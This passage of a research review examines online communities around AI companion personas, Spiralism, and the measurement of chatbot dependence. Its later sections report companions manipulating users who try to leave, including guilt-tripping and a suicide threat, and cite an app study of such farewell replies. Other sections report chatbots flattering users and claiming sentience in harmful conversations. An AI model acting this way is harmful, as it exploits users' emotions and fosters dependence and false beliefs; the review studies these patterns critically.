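The most elaborate ritual on record took place offline on 2 August 2025, when more than 200 people held a funeral in a San Francisco warehouse for Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic had retired twelve days earlier. *Claude Fans Threw a Funeral for Anthropic's Retired AI Model* (Robison, 2025), a first-hand report for WIRED, identified the organisers as Claude enthusiasts and young company founders. Staff from Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI attended. According to GovTech's *Which recently retired AI model had a real funeral?*, mourners laid flowers before a shrouded mannequin representing the model, and other mannequins represented other Claude models. The evening ended with hymns and a chant in AI-generated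 mock Latin meant to bring the model back. One speaker, quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, wondered whether "everything I am is downstream of listening to Claude 3 Sonnet".

Much of this was plainly theatre, but people can joke and mean it at the same time. The bigger limitation is that it was a single evening. There are many reasons 200 people in San Francisco's AI industry might attend a party, and the reports do not establish that the guests were a group before or after it.

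Mourning continued online. *In remembrance of Sonnet 3.6*, a later post on the discussion forum LessWrong, commemorates another Claude model and urges readers to think of its shutdown as a reversible coma. The name "Sonnet 3.6" is itself jargon, used by admirers for a model that Anthropic had released as an update to Sonnet 3.5.

### Mutual duty and the developer's part

About 19% of the posts from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI offered help to other members. Much of the advice is technical, such as how to back up important conversations before an update, or how to save a companion's description of its own style and paste it back in when the personality drifts. This is similar to a Saab driver stopping to help another Saab driver at the roadside. The other half of moral responsibility, reproaching people who leave, does not appear in the published findings.

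Neuro-sama's fans direct their sense of duty mainly towards the characters. The viewers who rallied to support Evil Neuro were protecting a persona, and Ye and colleagues report little about any duty fans feel towards each other. The live chat carried 550,628 messages in under 21 hours, more than seven a second, which is too fast for most conversations between viewers. If fans help one another, they probably do so in their Discord and QQ groups, whose messages the researchers did not analyse.

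Developers' involvement in these groups varies widely. Members run r/MyBoyfriendIsAI themselves, and its moderators object to outsiders who approach members without permission. Neuro-sama's developer, known as Vedal, appears on the streams, and 77% of paying fans said they paid partly to support him and his work. He is much closer to the fans than Harley-Davidson was to its riders.

Anthropic did not organise the Claude funeral, as far as the reports show, but it has since responded to users' attachment to its models. Its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* lists the effect on users who value a particular model among the drawbacks of retiring it. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*, the company retired Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users and gave it a weekly newsletter, citing user demand among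 its reasons. Harley-Davidson similarly had to keep its core riders content.

Enthusiasm for a company is easily mistaken for attachment to a persona. Gazetteer SF's *The hottest club at Tech Week is a line* (2026) describes "Anthropic super fans" in a San Francisco queue, but the queue also had promotional coffee and free AI model credits.

### What most posts are about

Most posts on companion forums are about something other than love for a chatbot, which is the strongest reason to doubt that these forums are communities of people in love with their chatbots. For *Me and My Bot*, Fabes (2026) searched eleven Reddit forums for 21 words and phrases, including "soulmate", "my Replika" and "can't live without". He then removed two official company forums, which were mostly announcements and support threads, leaving 5,504 posts. Three language models from different developers coded each post,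 and disagreements were settled by majority vote.

Only 45% of the posts were about the poster's own relationship with a bot, even though the search terms favoured such posts. The rest were about other people's bots or bots in general, and their most common subject was technical matters (43%). Of these remaining posts, 85% expressed none of the poster's emotions, compared with 33% of posts about the poster's own bot. Overall, about 38% of posts expressed some emotion.

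Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi (2026), in *Technically Love*, reached a similar result with a much narrower sample. They filtered 1.38 million posts from 60 forums for people who disclosed a romantic or sexual relationship with an AI, which left 3,292 posts from 2017 to 2025. Software sorted these into 28 topics, which the researchers combined into five groups. Technical issues accounted for 31%, the platforms' rules and moderation for 26%, and disturbing or unwanted behaviour by the bot for 20%. Another 17% concerned the user's own behaviour and its consequences. Explicitly positive accounts of intimacy made up 6%, and their share fell over the years.

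So even people who describe a romance with an AI mostly write about other things in public. This is good evidence that not every companion forum is a group of devotees. It is weaker evidence that the forums aren't communities, because members of brand communities exchange technical advice too. Someone who asks about a lost chat log may want customer service or may be turning to friends, and neither analysis covered the replies that would show which.

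Chang and colleagues also found that 91% of authors appeared only once. This is weak evidence that most were passers-by, because the filter kept roughly one post in 420, so somebody who wrote in a forum every week could easily appear once or not at all. The unfiltered collection averaged about three and a half posts per author, which is still low, though there could still be a small core of regulars.

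### How sampling and coding distort the counts

Keyword searches inflate the apparent share of posts about whatever the keywords describe. If 100 of a forum's 1,000 posts are about the author's own relationship, a search that catches 80% of those and 10% of the others returns 80 relationship posts and 90 others. Relationship posts then appear to make up 47% of the forum instead of 10%. Fabes acknowledges this bias and considers his finding all the more striking because of it. However, some of his search terms were less romantic, such as "feels like" and "heard", and would also bring in complaints about an update. He also capped each search at 100 posts per forum, which gives small forums far more weight than weighting by size would.

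The filter that Chang and colleagues used may instead favor posts about breakdowns and departures. They built it from an initial set of posts containing phrases such as "bug ruined our chats" and "deleted my Replika", as well as "I'm in love".

A sample of top posts over-represents whatever readers upvote. On r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, that probably means attractive pictures, happy announcements and dramatic losses rather than dull questions and lukewarm relationships. The sample also ends in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and many members were grieving, which presumably increased the share of posts about model updates.

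Coding by language models adds another problem, because the models often disagree. Pataranutaporn and colleagues repeated their labelling with a second model. On questions that allowed several answers, only about half of the labels chosen by either model were chosen by both. Fabes's three models all agreed on whether a post was about the author's own bot only 60% of the time. A human check on 125 posts matched the models on about 87% of codes, but Fabes was the only human coder. Agreement is better for simple categories. For Neuro-sama's chat, agreement between a human coder and the model scored above 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

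The other problem is the coding rules. Fabes required the models to point to an explicit emotional word, so "third update this month and he's forgotten my name again" might count as unemotional. Chang and colleagues gave each post only one topic. Their example of a technical post comes from a man who calls his Replika his wife, says he loves her and asks how to improve her memory. The 6% therefore measures how often happy intimacy was the main subject, and understates how often people expressed love. The finding that 72% of users on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI were single also counts every post that did not mention a human partner as coming from a single person.

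These errors skew the results in different directions, and they are too large for the exact percentages to be reliable. The broad result is probably still right, because technical matters and platform rules took up much of the discussion in two different samples.

### Which groups are communities?

r/MyBoyfriendIsAI is probably a community. It has a common identity, rules, rituals and a habit of mutual help, although its members are devoted to a type of relationship and mostly to separate, private personas. Neuro-sama's organised fans come closest to a brand community, with one shared persona and a name for themselves. Neither group has been shown to be a subculture of consumption like the Harley riders, because evidence of rank by commitment is missing.

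Official forums such as r/ReplikaOfficial and r/JanitorAI_Official are for product support. In the big unofficial ones, including r/CharacterAI and r/replika, most discussion seems to be practical, but users also post love stories and appeals for comfort, and there may be circles of regulars.

Neuro-sama's live chat has much in common with a brand public, because the crowd is focused on the same character and most people have little chance to talk to each other. Posts under #keep4o, the hashtag of the campaign to save GPT-4o, may also form a brand public, as may the Japanese blog posts Ueno describes, in which users publish prompts and conversations with AI partners they have made in ChatGPT or Gemini. The Claude funeral was a shared ritual, but too little is known about the people behind it to classify them.

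All of these verdicts are provisional, because none of these studies traced whether the same people kept replying to each other.

| Criterion | Verdict | r/MyBoyfriendIsAI | Neuro-sama's fans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared identity | Met | Members speak as a group and defend it against critics | They call themselves "The Swarm" |
| Hierarchy | Not shown | Moderators and tutorial writers, but no known ranking | Paying buys influence over the stream; its effect on standing is unknown |
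| Ethos | Partly met | Similar origin stories and a stated refusal to judge | Consistency valued, but members differ on what the character is |
| Jargon | Partly met | Coinages in individual posts | A widely recognised set of memes |
| Rituals | Met | Introductions, picture threads, shared weddings and anniversaries | Birthday streams and other special events |
| Mutual duty | Partly met | Frequent help; no evidence of reproach for leaving | Duty mainly towards the characters |
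| Barriers to entry | Weak | Approval to post, and fear of ridicule | Almost none |
| Company's role | Varies | Self-governing | Developer appears on the streams |
| Lasting ties | Untested | Replies between members not traced | Fan-group conversations not analysed |

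## How does belonging affect identity, beliefs and views of outsiders?

Committed Harley riders came to see the motorcycle and the group's values as part of who they were. Some people with AI personas describe equally deep changes, but the cause is harder to identify because a persona, unlike a motorcycle, talks to its user about the user. Someone who changes after joining a companion forum has probably spent far longer talking to the persona than to other members, so either the persona or the forum could be the cause.

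### Possessions, loved objects and personas

The idea of the extended self comes from Russell Belk's *Possessions and the Extended Self* (1988). According to Belk, a thing can become part of the self when its owner controls it, makes it or comes to know it well. Losing it can then feel like an injury to the person. Belk gave the example of burglary victims who said they felt violated.

Belk revised the theory for digital goods in 2013. By then people kept photographs and music as files and appeared online as avatars. Friends who commented on a person's posts or tagged them in pictures helped build that person's identity, a process Belk called co-construction. Phones and websites also stored much of the record people use to piece together their own past.

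For *Beyond the Extended Self* (2005), Aaron Ahuvia interviewed people about the things and activities they loved. These often mattered because of their place in a person's life story, especially where two versions of the self conflicted. Some people rejected one version, some compromised, and some found an object that fully expressed both. For example, a lawyer who grew up on a farm might refuse to own anything rustic, buy a stylish car that can just about manage a dirt track, or put her grandmother's kitchen table in the middle of a modern flat.

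A companion persona meets Belk's conditions for becoming part of the self. Its user may have written its description, regularly corrects its replies and knows its habits in detail. The persona also helps shape the user's sense of self, a role Belk gave to friends. Suppose a woman tells her companion that she spoke up in a meeting and now regrets it. The companion replies that she tells the truth when others won't. The memory system saves that description, and it reappears a week later when she is deciding whether to complain to her landlord. The description may then affect her decision, even though she didn't write it.

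A friend might also reassure a user after a difficult meeting, but a friend who was there might think she had been rude. An AI companion has only her account, so its praise can become excessive. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. More than a third of the chatbots' messages attributed great importance to the user or the user's ideas. One predicted that the user would be interviewed, validated and "probably heavily recruited". The researchers had looked for people who had been harmed, so ordinary conversations presumably contain much less of this.

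### Performers and directors on Character.AI

Ma and colleagues examined how users of Character.AI present themselves and shape their characters. They collected highly ranked posts and their comments from r/CharacterAI, covering October 2022 to March 2025. Three researchers read a sample and drew up a list of themes, and a language model, GPT-4o-mini, then used the list to label all 22,374 texts. The themes came partly from identity negotiation theory, which holds that people work out who they are by communicating and feel secure when others endorse the identity they want.

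Ma and colleagues concluded that users are both performers and directors. As performers, they play a version of themselves or someone else, such as a dragon, a ghost or a delinquent. One lesbian user sometimes played romances with male characters because it was fun to be someone she wasn't. As directors, users write a character's description, supply sample dialogue, and edit or regenerate replies that don't fit the character. Directing seems to be the more common topic, since about 18% of the texts dealt with shaping or correcting a character's identity and about 8% dealt with the user's own.

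Some users tried out an identity that they later adopted elsewhere. One user, who was already questioning his gender, asked the bots to use "he" and "him", found it felt right, and concluded that he was trans. He was apparently replying to another member who had said the same. Forum exchanges like this can show people who have experimented privately that somebody else has been through it.

Creative work accounted for about 8% of the texts. One user had practised dialogue through role-play and gone back to writing fiction after a long break. A toymaker sold plush animals that came with their own Character.AI characters.

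Chatbots can also replace what users say about themselves with a stock figure from fiction. A user who was 5 feet 5 inches tall specified a character of 5 feet 3, but the character still "towers over" the user, as romantic heroes tend to. Another had to keep correcting a bot that called him "she", apparently because fans had written the character for stories about love between women. One person added a line about having blood and bones so that the bots would stop calling them an AI. An adult who wants an amusing story can ignore this, but it may matter more to someone using the character to find out how a new identity feels.

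An AI companion's response is not always kind. One user, role-playing a reconciliation with an unfaithful partner, read that they "just weren't enough" and realised they were crying. The line was part of the story, but it matched a fear the user already had.

The numbers for emotional effects are much less reliable than those for identity. The model labelled about 20% of the texts as showing emotional attachment, but in a test on 400 texts it found emotional outcomes in 74, while human coders found them in only 33. The true share could therefore be less than half as large. The study also used forum posts rather than the conversations themselves, so it can show that some people value what they discovered about themselves, but not how many tried the same thing and discovered nothing.

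### Shared beliefs and Spiralism

Members can also come to share beliefs about what the persona is. The LessWrong essay *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) described Reddit users who began posting on behalf of AI personas that claimed to be conscious. Most used ChatGPT, probably with GPT-4o. In a typical case, the user reported around April 2025 that their AI had "awakened", then introduced it on forums about AI sentience with a long statement the AI had written. The user called themselves and the persona a "dyad".

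These users exchanged "seeds", prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot, and "spores", saved descriptions that let a persona continue elsewhere. Many of the texts were about "the Spiral", a symbol of consciousness, unity among AIs and growth through repetition. Lopez calls this quasi-religious outlook Spiralism. Some pairs of users and AI personas also campaigned for legal rights for AI, and Lopez considered this campaigning legitimate and mostly honest.

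Lopez searched hundreds, possibly thousands, of accounts by hand and chose not to use AI to find or record cases. In the discussion below the essay, Lopez reported 115 recorded cases and guessed that the total was between 2,000 and tens of thousands. The results are good evidence that the pattern existed but poor evidence of how common or harmful it was, because the search had no sampling rule and Lopez judged people's lives from their posts.

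Beginners in a Harley group learned its beliefs from other riders, but Spiralists may have learned much of theirs from the chatbot before they met each other. Lopez noticed that some were upset to find strangers publishing what they had taken for their own insights, as if someone had leaked or stolen them. Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026), in *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, cite evidence that some language models drift towards the same spiritual themes when left to talk to each other. So the fact that many people write about spirals doesn't by itself show that they influenced one another. The forum may confirm a belief that members already held when they arrived, and Pollak and colleagues describe considerable mutual validation in these groups.

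They also suggest why such beliefs could form quickly. In some charismatic churches, worshippers practise for months before they experience God's voice as coming from outside themselves, because at first they have to imagine both sides of the conversation. A chatbot supplies the other side from the first conversation, so its users may not need that practice. This argument is theoretical, and nobody has measured how long the process takes in chatbot users.

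Groups built around a product have taken on religious themes before. *Brands* (Shachar, Erdem and colleagues, 2010) cites earlier research on users of Apple's discontinued Newton, who told stories of persecution, of faith rewarded, and of miraculous recovery and resurrection. In the paper's own experiments, people reminded of religion relied less on brand names when choosing products that express the self, such as clothes, but not when choosing batteries. The researchers concluded that brands and religion can both give people a way to express their self-worth. A persona that praises its user and promises a part in a new era might offer something similar, though no one has tested this. Chatbots wrote much of the text that spread Spiralism, whereas Newton users came up with their stories themselves.

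### Was "parasitic" the right word?

Lopez called a persona parasitic if it harmed its user and got the user to spread it. Lopez thought many cases were benign but most were parasitic, mainly because the personas reinforced users' false beliefs, including an inflated sense of their own importance.

The main objection in the discussion came from a commenter who said Lopez had studied the texts closely but said little about what the people involved believed. The commenter compared this to describing Christianity as an unusual kind of writing that makes its hosts put up large buildings and recruit others, without mentioning that Christians think it is true. Someone who believes a conscious being is in trouble has an obvious reason to post on its behalf. If the belief is wrong, that person is a misguided altruist, not an infected host.

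Another reader defended Lopez's approach, arguing that texts that prompt people to copy them will spread whether or not their claims are true. The first commenter replied that people do the copying, so a theory of what spreads must explain why they choose to. This seems right, and Lopez's own explanation was partly psychological. Lopez said that most of these users took Spiralism at least somewhat seriously and felt hopeful, energised and special for having been there early. But Lopez also maintained that a relationship can be harmful even when the motives behind it are good.

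Other commenters thought the humans were driving the process and the model was amplifying their ideas. *Persona Parasitology*, a later post, examined what the parasite comparison predicts. Until the comparison predicts something that the altruism account doesn't, such as which personas will spread, the word "parasite" mostly expresses a judgement about harm.

The evidence for that judgement is thin. One commenter described an episode lasting from April to about late June 2025, with high energy, little appetite, grandiose ideas and a feeling that the AI was connected directly to their brain. Another reader called this textbook mania and advised them to see a psychologist. Lopez suspected that the median case was a somewhat milder version of this and hoped to do more research. Nobody appears to have published a systematic follow-up of Lopez's cases.

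Moore and colleagues studied 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 users. A language model coded the messages, and the researchers checked some of the coding. All 19 users wrote at some point as though the chatbot were sentient, and in all but one of the logs the chatbot claimed or implied that it was. The chatbot was much more likely to do so in its next few messages after a user expressed romantic interest. This suggests that some of these beliefs developed during the conversations, with each side's statements encouraging the other's. The study does not show how such conversations affect most people, because everyone in it had reported harm and the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion.

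### Believing that a persona is conscious

People disagree about whether any current AI system is conscious, and nobody has a test that would settle it. A person who thinks their companion has some kind of inner life may have reasoned carefully, for instance by noticing that it talks about itself consistently or by deciding that it is safer to be kind to something that might have feelings. Others believe it more the way they would believe something about a friend, because it fits all their interactions with the companion.

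According to Pollak and colleagues, polls suggest that about 10% of adults think AI is already conscious, and a similar share think it may become so. Yet people who say this in public are often called deluded.

Standard psychiatric definitions don't support calling the belief a delusion based on its content alone. The American manual, DSM-5, describes delusions as fixed beliefs that resist change despite conflicting evidence, and it is unclear what would count as evidence here. The international manual, ICD-11, also requires that a belief fall outside what the person's culture ordinarily accepts, which is hard to say of a belief held by one adult in ten. Pollak and colleagues suggest that clinicians may need to give more weight to how a belief affects a person's life. By that standard, a man who says goodnight to his companion in case it can feel neglected, but who sleeps well and goes to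 work, is in a different position from one who leaves his job because his companion has told him he is a prophet.

Moore and colleagues coded a user's belief that the chatbot was sentient as delusional. Because this coding treats the belief as a symptom from the start, their figures can't show whether it is harmful in itself.

If members think the persona is conscious, a critic who calls it a toy is insulting someone they love, and a member who loses interest may seem to be abandoning it. Motorcycle riders could be just as loyal, but few of them thought a motorcycle could feel insulted or abandoned. r/MyBoyfriendIsAI bans debate about AI consciousness, which avoids part of this problem.

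### How criticism can become part of an identity

Hummer owners are a well-studied example of people who built part of their identity around being disliked. The Hummer was a very large car derived from an American military vehicle, and its critics considered it wasteful, dangerous and selfish. For *Consumer Identity Work as Moral Protagonism* (2010), Luedicke, Thompson and Giesler read websites for and against the car, and one of them interviewed 20 owners in California for between one and a half and four hours each.

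Hummer owners treated criticism of the car as an attack on American freedom, so they saw themselves as defending that freedom even when driving to the shops. One owner in Chicago wrote that a Saab driver made a rude gesture at him and, when he pulled up alongside, blamed him for the war in Iraq. The owner replied that the man was lucky to live in a country where he could say so, and that buying a Hummer had at least kept Americans in work.

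This self-image depended on having opponents. Luedicke and colleagues describe the critics as a foil. The owners' favourite targets were drivers of the Toyota Prius, a hybrid car popular with environmentalists. Owners accused such people of hypocrisy for flying in private jets or living in mansions. They also pointed to their own good works, including volunteers who spent three months helping after Hurricane Katrina.

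The study shows how some owners used criticism, but not that criticism made them more loyal. It had no comparison group of owners who had never been insulted or people who had sold their Hummers out of embarrassment. Four of the 20 interviewees also sold Hummers for a living, which gave them another reason to defend the car.

Companion users can tell a similar story about themselves. Some members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI already respond to mockery by accusing their critics of bullying. Users who believe AIs deserve rights can go further and see themselves as early defenders of a mistreated group. Lopez's Spiralists most closely resemble the Hummer owners, because their cause gives them both a mission and opponents.

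The comparison is seriously weakened by the fact that Hummer owners couldn't hide their cars in traffic. They had to put up with the gestures or sell the car. A companion is on a phone, and most people who fear ridicule can keep quiet about it. Stigma may therefore give a moral identity to the few who speak publicly and mainly lead everyone else to hide their use. Researchers who read only public posts would then see the defiance but miss most of the secrecy.

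### Secrecy, and the relief of finding others

About 2.5% of the texts that Ma and colleagues studied were about embarrassment, mostly at the thought of someone reading the user's chats. One user felt that their life would be over if anyone they knew saw the chats, and stopped using their real name. Another never based a character on themselves, so that they could say the chats belonged to someone else. Fear of exposure therefore affected which identities these users tried out, as well as whom they told.

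A teenager exploring their gender may have good reasons to keep their conversations with a chatbot secret, but secrecy also means that nobody else can question what is said. Pollak and colleagues argue that an intimate relationship with a powerful partner, combined with little outside checking, can lead susceptible people into unusual beliefs. They base this on research into cults, controlling relationships and delusions shared by two people. A chatbot could put someone in a similar position if they regard it as far more knowledgeable than themselves.

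Finding a group lets people stop keeping an AI partner secret without the risk of telling their family, which helps explain the relief that members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI describe. But a forum of people with AI partners is sympathetic to a relationship that a sister or an old friend might question. Confiding in the forum can also help members feel able to tell family or friends. If it makes telling them feel unnecessary, members may be less lonely but have no more outside advice than before.

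People who leave also look for company. Michigan Public (2026) reported on the Human Line, a support group of about 200 people that began with a handful of people talking on Reddit. Some members are recovering from what they call "spirals" with a chatbot, while others are relatives and friends of people who had them. Many of the users in Moore and colleagues' study came from this group, so that research mostly reflects the views of people who now regret what happened. Forum research is skewed the other way because it mostly covers people who stayed.

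None of this research followed companion users over time to see whether ridicule strengthens their commitment, leads them to hide their use or persuades them to stop. All three probably happen, and the Hummer study gives researchers a reason to look for stronger commitment.

### Do members reject rival models?

Mac users called people who switched to a PC turncoats, but users of general AI assistants seem much less exclusive. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed people in late 2025 about seven platforms (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok, Mistral and Llama). Of the 170 active users who gave complete answers to this question, 82% had used at least two of the platforms in the previous six months, and 53% had used at least three.

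These respondents came from online technology forums and professional networks, and half were software developers or students. The survey asked about work and study rather than friendship or romance. It is therefore evidence against exclusive use among technically minded people, but it doesn't test exclusive use among people with AI companions. People can also use several platforms and still be loyal to one. A woman might write her reports with Gemini all day and regard only Claude as a friend.

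Companion users who are exclusive seem to be exclusive about the persona rather than the model. Lopez found that user-AI pairs often moved a persona from ChatGPT to other companies' models, and one commenter had recreated the same character on Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi. Some users in Moore and colleagues' study had rituals and coded messages for checking that a new session still contained "their" chatbot. On Character.AI, a fan of the sea god Poseidon wanted the version from the video game *Hades*, not the one from the *Percy Jackson* novels.

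One Character.AI user wanted to talk to a pirate husband, two vampire husbands and a Viking husband. Role-players may treat characters as a cast, while people in a long relationship with one companion treat it as a partner. Asking people only which app they use would not reveal this difference.

### Growth and narrowing

The man who worked out that he was trans and the Reddit user who now posts only about the Spiral both changed through talking to a chatbot. The man gained an understanding of himself that he could take into the rest of his life. Lopez saw the previous interests of users like the Reddit poster disappear from their accounts, until in some cases the AI was writing nearly every comment. If the rest of a user's life had changed in the same way, most people would call that a narrowing of the self.

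However, a Reddit account shows only a small part of a person's life, and some users keep a separate account for each interest. New parents and people training for a marathon can also end up talking about little else. To establish that users' lives have narrowed, a researcher would have to ask about their work, friends and offline hobbies, and preferably compare the answers with those of people who had recently taken up another absorbing interest.

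The member's own opinion counts for a lot, particularly on questions such as gender, where no outsider is better placed to judge. It is less reliable in the first months of an "awakening", when the person, like a new biker still learning to fit in, may be very enthusiastic and later see it differently. It would help to ask again after a year, and to ask whether the confidence or the writing continues when the person isn't using the chatbot.

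At least some of the narrowing appears reversible. Lopez noticed that from August 2025, when OpenAI temporarily withdrew GPT-4o, many of the accounts began returning to their old subjects, and their owners gradually went back to writing their own comments.

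## When does attachment to a persona become dependence?

Attachment to a persona becomes dependence when a person feels unable to cut down, or carries on despite harm. Someone who now posts only about one AI may be dependent on it, or may just be absorbed in it. Much of the research on AI dependence is poorly suited to telling the two apart because it measures enthusiasm, sadness at parting or a few extra minutes of chat. It has also mostly studied people individually, so the effect of belonging to a group remains unclear.

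### Use, attachment and reliance

Researchers use the terms dependence, addiction and overreliance inconsistently. In *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 studies of "problematic AI use" and found that some treated the terms as synonyms while others distinguished between them. The studies mainly covered compulsive use, letting AI do one's thinking, and emotional dependence. These can occur separately. For example, a student who can't plan an essay without ChatGPT may feel no affection for it, and a woman who loves her AI companion may never ask it for practical help.

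| | Example | When it would also be dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent use | A novelist role-plays with her characters for three hours every evening | She wants to stop after one hour and repeatedly fails |
| Attachment | A widower says goodnight to his companion and would miss it | He keeps cancelling on his friends to stay with it, and regrets it each time |
| Practical reliance | A student plans every essay with ChatGPT | He is failing exams for lack of practice and still can't leave it alone |

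Namvarpour and colleagues, who studied Reddit posts probably written by teenagers, judged dependence by what the chatbot had displaced in users' lives. One user described chatting almost every day, which is ordinary for an app, but also giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. Another did well in several hard classes, so the problem would not have shown in their grades, but they took no pleasure in doing well because they were thinking about the chatbot while the teacher spoke.

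Of the 3,930 posts, chosen partly for signs of overuse, 1,730 mentioned guilt, stigma, trouble with schoolwork, too much screen time or loss of control. That category is broader than dependence, since a teenager can feel ashamed of a harmless habit.

### How questionnaires can mistake enthusiasm for addiction

Many questionnaires on AI dependence borrow their structure from research on other addictions. Griffiths, in *Is “Loss of Control” Always a Consequence of Addiction?*, describes an influential model with six components:

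- **Salience:** the activity dominates the person's life and thoughts.
- **Mood modification:** the person uses it to change how they feel.
- **Tolerance:** they need more of it to get the same effect.
- **Withdrawal:** they feel bad without it.
- **Conflict:** it causes trouble with other people, with work or within themselves.
- **Relapse:** they return to it after cutting down.

In a typical questionnaire, people rate how far they agree with statements based on such components, and researchers add up the ratings. Suppose there are six statements, each scored from 1 to 5. A woman who happily writes stories with her companion every evening might score 5 for salience, 5 for mood modification, 4 for tolerance, 2 for withdrawal, and 1 each for conflict and relapse. A man who no longer much enjoys his companion, but has tried to stop several times and keeps missing work, might score 2 on each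 of the first three and 4 on each of the others. Both total 18. The woman would not count as addicted under Griffiths's model, because it requires all six components, but a total score doesn't show whether all six are present.

Research on social media suggests that addiction scales can count ordinary behaviour as a symptom. *Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior* (2026) reanalysed answers from 190,335 school pupils in 40 countries. A model that separated salience and tolerance from the other items fitted the answers slightly better than one with a single score. The other items had weak links with psychological and sleep problems, while salience and tolerance had almost none. In *Development of an Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire (O-FAQ)*, Satchell, Fido and colleagues (2020) reworded social media addiction scales to ask about spending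 time with friends, which showed how easily the method can be applied to normal social life. People would score points for looking forward to seeing friends and feeling low when they cancel.

AI questionnaires have similar faults. Dagnino and colleagues found scales adapted from research on smartphones, social media and computers, and one study that took seven items from a scale for fast-food addiction. Another study combined "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT", which describes dependence, with "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend", which describes attachment, in the same measure. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) measures attachment separately, which is better. Yet one of its withdrawal items is about whether people could see themselves feeling bad without their companion for some time, which most people would say of a friend.

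In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, the item "I find it difficult to control my use of AI chatbots" did not reliably separate dependent participants from the rest. The median answer in both groups was the lowest on the scale. Dependence in this study probably meant something milder than loss of control, although the sample may have been too small to show a difference.

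In *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) argued that calling chatbot use an addiction requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, distress and trouble functioning, and that existing studies did not provide it. Their argument is a good reason not to treat high scorers as addicts, but it doesn't justify doubting a person who says they have tried to stop and failed.

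### A one-year follow-up

Few studies have followed the same people for long. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, surveyed 114 American adults a year after asking them why they used AI. Scores for problematic use averaged 1.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and only seven people scored above the midpoint. Those who had earlier reported any use of AI for company, or to escape their problems, scored about half a point higher than those who had not.

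What people used AI for seemed to matter more than how often they used it. In the statistical model, emotional use accounted for roughly three times as much of the link between earlier motives and later problems as frequency did. However, the researchers measured emotional use and problematic use in the same survey, and the two measures overlap. The emotional use measure covers using AI to manage feelings, and the problematic use measure includes turning to it to relieve helplessness or anxiety.

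Suh and colleagues also left out the original scale's item about failed attempts to cut down, because another questionnaire in the survey asked about something similar, and they added an item about becoming fully absorbed. Both changes made the score reflect enthusiasm more and dependence less. People who dropped out were younger, more impulsive and more likely to have reported a mental health condition than those who stayed (74% compared with 47%), so the survey may have lost some of those most at risk.

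### How leaving becomes harder

Dependence on a companion could plausibly develop in four steps:

1. **Disclosure.** A person tells the chatbot something they have told nobody else, perhaps because it is two in the morning and nobody is there to judge them.
2. **Responsive reply.** The chatbot answers that particular worry at once, and usually kindly, which makes the next disclosure easier.
3. **Accumulated history.** The companion refers to earlier conversations and the user gets to know its habits. Confiding in anyone else would mean starting from the beginning.
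4. **Rising cost of leaving.** Stopping now means losing the history, and perhaps feeling guilty towards a character that seems to mind.

The first three steps also occur in good friendships. The danger comes when people stay mainly because leaving would hurt, even though the companion no longer does them much good.

The posts in Namvarpour and colleagues' study illustrate the later steps. One user kept renewing a subscription because losing access felt unbearable. Another felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot. A third copied old conversations into a new account to keep the same characters. A fourth thought that a character rebuilt on another service would not feel like the same companion. Another woke to find the site unavailable and had a panic attack. But different people wrote these posts, so they don't show that anyone went through all four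 steps in order.

### Companions that resist a goodbye

Some companions write messages that make leaving harder. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI as young adults. Thirteen also shared parts of their chat histories in a diary exercise, so the researchers could read some of the companions' messages. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) describes a very similar group of 16, so the two papers probably draw on the same people and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

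One woman told her companion every morning that she loved him, and he kept asking whether she was only there because he met a need. When a student mentioned being tired of studying, his companion replied that she now wondered whether he would stop talking to her once his life improved. In the most extreme case, a woman on Character.AI tried to leave a possessive character, which replied that it would kill itself if she did. The relationship ended, but she was afraid to try another.

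Chen and Hiniker describe these replies as manipulative design that serves the companies' interests. One woman's account supports that fairly well. When she argued with her AI boyfriend, he would block her, and winning him back used up her free messages, so she had to pay for more. The suicide threat is harder to attribute, because another user had based that character on a mentally ill figure from a book, and the model may only have been playing the part. A company should still prevent such a threat, whatever its cause.

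Six of the 16 relationships had ended, but one man who had decided to leave the app Kindroid went back because its animated characters seemed so alive. He also said his companion helped his mental health and was worth the $40 he paid. A failed attempt to leave is a sign of dependence, but he may well be better off for having stayed.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how often six companion apps reply manipulatively when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user in 1,200 short chats, 200 on each app, and said goodbye after four exchanges. Two researchers judged the companion's reply, counting it as manipulative if, for example, it suggested that the user was leaving too soon, complained of neglect or described physically holding the user back.

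| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five was 37.4%. The result for Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, shows that a companion can let people leave. The replies came after only four exchanges, so they did not depend on a long relationship.

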